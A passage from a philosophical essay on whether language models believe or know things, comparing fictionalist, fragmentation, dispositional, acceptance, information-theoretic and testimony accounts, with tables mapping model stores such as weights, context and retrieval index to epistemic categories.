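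Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models also learn from their context. A few examples in a prompt can improve a model's later answers, and one study found that GPT-2 learned from them much as a Bayesian reasoner would. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore suggest that a model's activations may be occurrent beliefs, while its weights hold dispositional representations that aren't beliefs by Helton's standard because they can't respond to evidence. If they are right, a model whose weights favour "Nur-Sultan" could come to believe during one conversation that Kazakhstan's capital is Astana, without ever having a lasting belief about it.

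Hofweber and colleagues are more doubtful. They think rules for updating beliefs, such as Bayes' rule, don't yet apply to language models, because they find it unclear what evidence would be for a model. People get evidence by observing the world or communicating with others. The experiments partly support each side, since supporting evidence raised models' confidence, as it should, but irrelevant text also changed it.

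They also don't think that editing a model counts as the model changing its mind, because an edit alters it from outside without giving it a reason. A model that aims at truth should still end up with consistent beliefs after an edit. But Hase and colleagues made the edit to Grace Stone Coates's university in a small model that had only learned to predict text, so this account oddly implies that the model had no obligation to change her occupation as well.

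### Chatbots as characters in make-believe

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that the output of current chatbots is literally meaningless. According to the leading theories, words have meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, follows social conventions or has the right causal or social connection to the things described, and Mallory argues that current chatbots meet none of these requirements. Yet people learn from the output, and most of them don't seem to be deluded. Mallory's best explanation is that they are playing a game of make-believe in which the text is the speech of a fictional character.

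The text works like a prop in a play, where a banana can serve as the dagger that kills Caesar, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Joseph Weizenbaum, who invented ELIZA, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to the program, and he took her request as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she more likely wanted privacy, and was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

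Make-believe can also be a source of knowledge. People "ask" a pocket calculator for a sum and trust its "answer" because the marks on the screen reliably match the results of arithmetic. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* makes the related argument that models lack the intentions that meaning requires, but that people can still gain knowledge from the models' outputs.

On Mallory's account, a chatbot believes that Kazakhstan's capital is Astana only within a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a prop. If it later says "Nur-Sultan", the story has changed and the user has learned that the prop is unreliable, but the chatbot has not lost a belief. Fictionalism explains this instability almost too easily, since it would fit any pattern of answers.

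Evidence about models can still bear on the premises of Mallory's theory. Probes that find representations in a network don't refute it, because Mallory separates the content of a network's internal states from the meaning of its output. Evidence that models have intentions would matter more. Mallory applies the theory only to the chatbots that existed in 2023 and says later systems might differ. An agent that plans a task and deletes a file along the way has acted outside the game of make-believe, although an autopilot also acts on the world and few people would credit it with intentions.

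### Fragmented belief

Some accounts of human belief allow for a good deal of instability. In 1982 the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he had held three inconsistent beliefs about the town of Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In his view, his beliefs were divided into fragments. Each fragment was consistent and guided him in some situations, but the three beliefs never guided him all at once. When he noticed the conflict, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

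Andy Egan developed this idea, as did Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, who describe a person's state of mind partly by what information is available for which purpose. Someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt" but agree at once that "dreamt" is one. The information is available for recognizing the word but not for coming up with it.

If a model answers "Astana" to one wording of a question and "Nur-Sultan" to another, a defender of fragmentation could say that it has both beliefs and that the wording determines which is active. But if defenders can add a new fragment for each new wording, the theory fits any set of answers and can't predict which ones a model will give.

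To avoid this, a fragment has to produce more than a single answer. The wording that produces "Nur-Sultan" should also produce related claims, such as that the capital is named after the country's first president. When both names appear in the same context, the model should detect the conflict and try to resolve it, as Lewis did. The models that maintained wrong answers about people's birthplaces did badly on this test.

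### In-between belief

A person who is slowly forgetting a teacher's surname may recognise it on a list but fail to recall it at a party. On Schwitzgebel's dispositional theory, this person has some of the dispositions that go with believing that this was the teacher's name and lacks others. Schwitzgebel thinks that in mixed cases like this there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the person has the belief, and that the accurate approach is to describe the dispositions.

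The model with two answers would then be an in-between believer that the capital is Astana. The model that used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise it, would be an in-between believer in that law. This description avoids a verdict that the behaviour doesn't support, but it predicts very little, because we have to find out how the model behaves before we can apply it. It also needs a lower limit, because a program that picks one of the two names at random will often say "Astana" but shouldn't count as even a partial believer.

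To help decide between the two descriptions, researchers could use each style of wording to ask related questions, such as whom the capital is named after and when its name last changed. Each question should be asked in a separate conversation, because a model that has already said "Nur-Sultan" may give matching answers only because they fit the text it has already produced. If one style consistently brought out the facts of 2020 and the other those of 2023, the model would appear to have two fragments. If the answers were mixed within each style, it would be better to call the model an in-between believer.

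### Who the believer would be

When we ask whether a language model believes something, the believer could be the weights, a single conversation or the character the model portrays. The weights are the most lasting of these, since every conversation with a deployed model uses the same ones. A belief held by the weights should therefore show up whenever someone asks about it, however they word the question.

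Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, whose characters have separate memories for work and home. Goldstein likewise thinks that each conversation is roughly its own agent, and that it is misguided to look for one set of beliefs for a whole model. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein, a model that writes poetry one day and plays chess the next is in effect two agents, and the chess player has no interest in poetry. If shared memory is what makes a single agent, a file of saved notes might join many conversations into one agent.

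Characters do not correspond one-to-one with models. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A model that claims to have thought of an object may not have settled on one. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies just as well. The model can therefore support several possible characters until the text rules some of them out. Mallory points out that a character can also outlast its software, since Siri has remained the same character while the programs behind it have changed.

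How stable a belief is depends on which of these candidates is supposed to have it. Suppose researchers hold ten conversations with a model and ask for Kazakhstan's capital five times in each. In six conversations it always says "Astana", and in the other four it always says "Nur-Sultan". The answers within each conversation always agree, so a belief attributed to a single conversation looks stable. But only 21 of the 45 pairs of conversations agree (15 on "Astana" and 6 on "Nur-Sultan"), or 47%, so a belief attributed to the weights looks unreliable.

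Other patterns reverse this result:

| Pattern of answers | Weights | One conversation | One character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation keeps to one name, but conversations differ | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
| A model plays both sides of an argument, and each side keeps its view | Depends on other conversations | Unstable | Stable |
| Every conversation starts with "Astana" and ends with "Nur-Sultan" after pressure | Stable when asked afresh | Unstable | Unstable |

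The scripted argument in which Gemma's representations swung back and forth resembles the second pattern. Many of the collapses under pressure resemble the third. Treating each conversation as a separate agent doesn't explain these collapses, because when Claude Sonnet 5 gives up a fact within 25 turns of one conversation, the same agent has changed its answer.

Anyone who waits for the results before choosing what counts as the believer, such as the weights or a single conversation, can make almost any system look stable. The choice should depend on something else, such as which candidate has a continuous memory or controls what the system does. By those criteria, the conversation is a plausible believer when an agent works on one long task. Someone who asks a single question in a new chat has more reason to care about the weights, because the conversation ends too soon to test whether its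 belief would last.

Treating conversations as separate agents also changes how to interpret experiments on wording, which often put each version of a question in a new conversation. Different answers can then be a disagreement between two agents rather than an inconsistency in one. But people who disagree about the name of a capital have usually read different things, whereas these agents share all their weights and differ only in the wording of their questions. If the agent that answers "Nur-Sultan" has a belief, it has no better reason for that belief than how the question was worded.

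## Categories other than belief for stored and retrieved information

The traditional analysis of knowledge requires belief, so on that analysis a language model without beliefs knows nothing. Some philosophers think a person can know something without believing it. Others have described states that hold or carry facts without being beliefs, and these descriptions may fit a network's weights or a search index better than "belief" does.

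### Knowing without believing

In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a student, Jean, who is certain that he knows no English history. Someone asks him when Queen Elizabeth died, and he answers 1603, though he feels that he is guessing. He gets so many dates right that he concludes he must know some history. Radford thought that Jean knew the date without believing it.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested whether ordinary speakers agree that someone can know a fact without believing it. They gave passers-by on a university campus one of five stories and asked either whether the character knew a fact or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version. In the story based on Radford's, Kate has studied hard for a history exam but panics in the last minute. She can't recall the year, so she guesses and writes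 1603. 87% of the people asked about knowledge said Kate knew the date, while 37% of those asked about belief said she believed it.

Across all five stories, 77% attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief. The gap was also large in the story about a professor who has good evidence that athletes are as able as her other students but treats them as if they weren't (63% against 23%). In two of the stories, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

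Following Gilbert Ryle, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that knowledge is a capacity to get something right, while belief is a tendency to act and think accordingly. Someone can have the capacity to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. Similarly, Kate could have the capacity to produce the date without the tendency to act and think accordingly.

Earlier critics had mostly replied that Kate doesn't know the date either, or that the case is too unclear to test a theory. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, argue that she both knows and believes it, but that her belief is dispositional and her panic masks it, much as packing can stop a fragile glass from breaking when something hits it. When they asked the same people whether Kate knew the date and whether she believed it, just over half still said that she knew it but didn't believe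 it. When they asked whether she believed it in the sense of holding the information in her mind, even if she couldn't access it, 61% said she both knew and believed it.

The clarified question comes close to asking whether Kate had stored the date, which Radford's supporters could accept. Even then, about a quarter of those who said she knew it denied that she believed it. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four further studies and argues that philosophers shouldn't assume without argument that knowledge requires belief. The experiments support that conclusion, but they don't refute the assumption.

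Kate partly resembles the models that had stored nearly all the facts in a test but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. On the capacity view, such a model might know facts that it doesn't believe. On Rose and Schaffer's view, it might also believe them, but the comparison with a mask works only when something unusual interferes. Twenty-five turns of pressure from a user could be a mask, but a short, plain question can't, so a model that fails to answer one isn't in Kate's position.

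### Five definitions of knowledge for language models

Researchers often say that a model knows a fact if it correctly completes one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compared this practice with five definitions from philosophy and adapted each one to language models. They take a model M to believe a proposition p if it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives. One of the definitions uses a stricter notion, which they write as belief⁺:

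1. M believes p.
2. M believes every proposition q that follows from p.
3. M believes no proposition q that implies that p is false.

Three of the five adapted definitions explicitly require p to be true.

| Definition and philosopher | When a model knows p | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | p is true and M believes⁺ p | Confidence in p, in what follows from it and in claims that conflict with it |
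| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | p is true, M believes p, and the belief has a justification that people can at least partly interpret | Confidence in p, plus sound reasoning or a training text that clearly states p |
| Knowledge as basic (Timothy Williamson) | M's "knowledge bank" includes p | Whether the network has a separate component for knowledge, which nobody has found |
| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | p is true, and M believes p only because it aims at truth | Whether M relied on a source and can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones |
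| Correct predictions (J. L. Austin) | M probably knows p, and probably knows the relevant claims it implies, by the true-belief definition | The same as for true belief, but only for relevant claims and allowing some errors |

The definitions only loosely match the philosophers' views. Nozick is best known for replacing justification with a requirement that beliefs track the truth. Williamson holds that knowledge entails belief, but a "knowledge bank" doesn't guarantee belief.

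Fierro and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, a small open model, against several of the definitions, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. Its outputs affirmed the claim and that platypuses have fur, but also that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. The model therefore failed the true-belief definition. It met the predictive definition because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right, and the justified one because it generated a step-by-step explanation of why platypuses count as mammals.

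The failure is weak evidence because many people would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that mammals in general don't. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so by the strict definition people would know almost nothing. The success is also weak evidence, since a model can write a sound explanation that played no part in its original answer.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. They asked how far each person agreed with a plain statement of each definition:

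| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Of the philosophers surveyed, 11% thought that language models knew things and 54% thought that they didn't. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. When asked whether models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. Models have improved a great deal since the survey, so the answers about existing models may have changed.

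The virtue definition was the most popular among the philosophers but is also one of the hardest to test. The experiments with implanted claims give some reason to doubt that models meet it, because labelling the training documents as synthetic did little to weaken most of the false claims.

### States cut off from general inference

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stephen Stich used the term "subdoxastic" for mental states that help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. An example is a rule of grammar that a speaker's brain applies but that the speaker can't state. People can normally become aware of their beliefs and combine them with almost any other belief to reach a conclusion, but they largely can't do either with subdoxastic states.

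Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule belongs to English grammar, then Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If the linguist also believes that the rule belongs to English grammar, they can easily infer that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is stored only in the part of the linguist's brain that processes sentences, they won't draw that conclusion.

Researchers could give a model an equally arbitrary instruction, such as to reply in French if Kazakhstan's capital is named after the country's first president, and otherwise in German. Suppose the model's weights favour "Nur-Sultan" as the capital's name. The model will reply in French if that stored association can take part in general inference, but the association won't affect the choice of language if it only makes the name likely after certain words.

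By this standard, the edit that changed the university a model gave for Grace Stone Coates, but not her occupation, produced a subdoxastic state. Training on thousands of documents produced states much closer to belief, because models used the false baking temperature to program ovens and estimate budgets. A network's weights may therefore hold both kinds of state, and many in between. Stich's other condition, awareness, is harder to apply because researchers can test whether a model reports a fact but not whether it is conscious of that fact.

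### Using a claim as a premise

L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) treats belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise when deciding what to do or think, whatever one feels about it. A defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent while privately doubting it. Unlike belief, acceptance is voluntary, and it commits a person to whatever they can see follows from the claim.

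Acceptance describes much of what models do with text in the context. When the context contained a single false sentence about who directed a film, GPT-5.5 nearly always followed it, but it rarely did so when told to use its own knowledge. The instruction changed only which claims the model should use as premises, and such a change affects acceptance but not belief.

Cohen's account fits less well on choice, because the user or developer sets the policy and the model follows it. A clerk ordered to treat every form as accurate arguably accepts the information on them, since the clerk could refuse. Whether a model could refuse in the relevant sense depends on whether it is an agent. A researcher can test the rest of the account by checking whether the model also uses the consequences of the supplied claim and stops using them when the instruction ends.

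Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel note that some philosophers, including Cohen, hold that knowledge requires acceptance instead of belief. If these philosophers are right, a model with no beliefs could still know the contents of a reliable document in its context.

### Signals that carry information

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) describes something that needs no mind at all. A signal r carries the information that s is F, for a receiver who already knows k, if and only if

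P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

A ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door if, under the existing conditions, nothing else would make it ring. It carries this information even if no one is home to hear it. On this definition there is no false information, because the signal guarantees the fact.

Dretske had a reason for demanding certainty. Suppose a claim passes from a decree to a news report, then to a search index, a model's answer and a saved note. If each of the four steps preserves the claim 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the claim gets through every step without error with probability

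0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

Dretske thought that information should survive a chain as long as every step carries it. If a probability of 0.9 were enough for a step to carry information, each step would carry the information from the step before, but the note might not carry the information in the decree.

Under this definition, an answer can be true by luck without being informative. A model whose training text ends in early 2022 may answer "Astana" because older texts outweigh newer ones. The answer is true today, but the model would have given it even if Kazakhstan had never restored the name, so it carries no information about the restoration. A 2019 news report in a retrieval index can still carry the information that Kazakhstan renamed the city Nur-Sultan that year.

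Few outputs of a language model meet Dretske's strict standard for information. When researchers say that activations carry information about truth, they usually mean only that a probe can use them to predict whether a statement is true better than chance. Even information that meets Dretske's standard isn't knowledge by itself, since he held that a person knows something only if the information causes them to believe it. An AI system could therefore supply information that causes its user to form a belief, without having that belief itself.

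### Knowledge in libraries

Karl Popper argued in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968) that theories, problems and arguments make up objective knowledge, which exists apart from anyone's state of mind. He imagined a disaster that destroys all machines and everyone's memory of how to use them. He thought civilisation could recover fairly soon if libraries and people's ability to learn from books survived, but that recovery would take thousands of years if the libraries were lost too.

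Popper argued that a book can contain objective knowledge without having a human author or an actual reader. If a computer printed tables of logarithms that nobody ever consulted, they would still contain objective knowledge, because someone could understand and use them.

A retrieval index fits this description well, because people can read its documents even when no model is running. The weights are a harder case, because people can extract many facts from a network by running it but can't read them directly from the file. The weights don't qualify if a text has to be readable as it stands, but they may if it is enough that some procedure could extract their content.

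Popper regarded all theories as open to error, so what he called objective knowledge can be false, and even an index of refuted theories would contain it. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to rely on what a system stores. Calling an index a record makes a weaker claim about its contents and directs attention to who made each entry, when, and from what source.

### Know-how

People also know how to do things, such as swim or speak a language. Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that this knowledge doesn't consist of having facts in mind. A skilled chess player needn't recite a rule before each move. Skill differs from mere habit because the skilled person adapts to new situations and corrects mistakes.

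Language models show flexible know-how when they write grammatical sentences about new subjects or repair a program after a test fails. Recall can also be partly a skill. For example, a model that listed Nepal's kings to find the tenth did more than produce a fixed response. One way to test for know-how is therefore to change the task so that a memorised response no longer works.

Classifying stored information as know-how avoids the question of belief only if know-how does not itself require belief. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something means knowing, of some particular way, that it is a way to do it. If they are right, know-how is a form of factual knowledge, which is usually thought to require belief.

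### What a model's answer gives its reader

When a model answers that the capital of Kazakhstan is Astana, the reader's reasons for trusting the answer depend on whether it is testimony, an instrument reading or a quotation. A person who testifies that the capital is Astana vouches for the claim. No one vouches for a thermometer reading in this way, and people trust it because the thermometer has been reliable. A quotation repeats someone else's claim, so it deserves as much trust as its source if it is copied accurately.

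*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the view that models resemble libraries, which pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. One difficulty is that models produce sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald reply that new text can inherit its meaning from existing text. If a page blows into a photocopier by accident, the copy is still meaningful. A simple program could also replace the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" to produce "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence takes its structure from one text and its name from another, and is meaningful even though it is false.

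The Plato sentence also shows why a reader needs more than inherited meaning. A photocopy of a careful biography inherits the biographer's evidence as well as the meaning, but the altered sentence has lost the evidence. Much of what a model produces from its weights combines many texts in this way, so the reader usually can't treat it as a quotation. When an answer is copied from a retrieved document, the reader can open the document and compare.

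Lederman and Mahowald think the library view has more trouble when a model invents a name for something new, because no earlier text used that name for that thing. This behaviour would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions, as interpretationism allows. Models would then be more like librarians, who can tell people things on their own account.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny even the inherited meaning. If someone asks a model whether any mammals can fly and it mentions a bat, they hold that nothing determines whether the word refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The reader takes it to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and useful. They call this reader-supplied meaning "ersatz meaning". They argue that models respond only to statistical patterns and would learn the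 same weights from a language that looked exactly like English but meant something else.

This last argument seems to rule out too much. A photocopier would also make the same marks from a page in that other language, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning. Their stronger argument is that a photocopier preserves the whole text, while a model recombines it.

If this view of meaning is right, a model asserts nothing, so its answers aren't testimony. The view leaves open how people learn from such answers, and whether mistaking them for assertions undermines a reader's justification. That probably depends on why the reader trusts the answer. A reader who trusts it because the chatbot seems to vouch for it has a bad reason, but one who trusts it because similar answers have proved right has a reason that doesn't depend on assertion.

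Lack of belief alone may not rule out testimony. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a teacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it accurately because the job requires it. The pupils can still gain knowledge from the lessons. But the teacher makes statements and takes responsibility for them, which a model may be unable to do. Philosophers who follow Thomas Reid think people may believe what they are told unless they have reason to doubt it, while those who follow David Hume require evidence that the speaker is reliable. Whether a model's answer counts as testimony therefore makes much difference to the reader only on Reid's view.

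Mallory uses the term "quasi-testimony" for what people learn from chatbots and compares it with learning from instruments. The philosopher Ernest Sosa treats an instrument's readings as answers to questions and considers the instrument reliable if it would tend to answer correctly. This account explains why someone can learn the capital of Burkina Faso from Siri but not from a Ouija board, though both spell out words.

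A language model's reliability varies with the subject and wording of a question, so accuracy on famous capitals is little evidence of accuracy on obscure ones. By contrast, a calculator that adds small numbers correctly will probably add large ones correctly too. A model's stated confidence helps only if it is calibrated for that kind of question. To rely on an answer from the model's weights, a reader needs a record of its success on similar questions. If the answer comes from a document, the reader needs a good source and some assurance that the model reported it correctly.

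### The stores and the categories

The table lists the closest category for each store, but several categories can apply to one store. For example, a document can carry information and also serve as a premise.

| Store | Closest category | Reason | Where philosophers would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Subdoxastic states for isolated associations, know-how for the network's wider abilities | Some associations work only after certain cues, but the network as a whole can use many facts flexibly | Schwitzgebel's account would count stable, well-integrated facts as beliefs, at least in the sense that leaves out experience. Hofweber and colleagues would deny that pre-training alone produces any |
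| Activations | Information in the weaker, statistical sense, and sometimes a belief-like state | Probes can predict truth from them, and steering them changes the answer | Goldstein and Levinstein think that they may be occurrent beliefs. Friedman and Duede object that probes can't tell belief from acceptance |
| Context | Acceptance | Instructions largely determine whether the model uses a text as a premise | Cohen's requirement of choice may exclude a model that only follows instructions |
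| Retrieval index | Objective knowledge, or a record | It keeps readable claims whether or not anyone uses them, including claims that conflict | Traditional epistemologists hold that there is no knowledge without a knower |
| Memory file | A record | It preserves a claim between conversations, often without its source or date | Clark and Chalmers's argument could make it part of a system's beliefs, if the system has any. Rupert would say that the belief forms only on reading |
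| Live tool result | An instrument reading if it comes from a sensor or calculator, a quotation if it comes from a web page | Its reliability comes from the tool or source, not from the model | Dretske would count it as information only if it rules out error under normal conditions |
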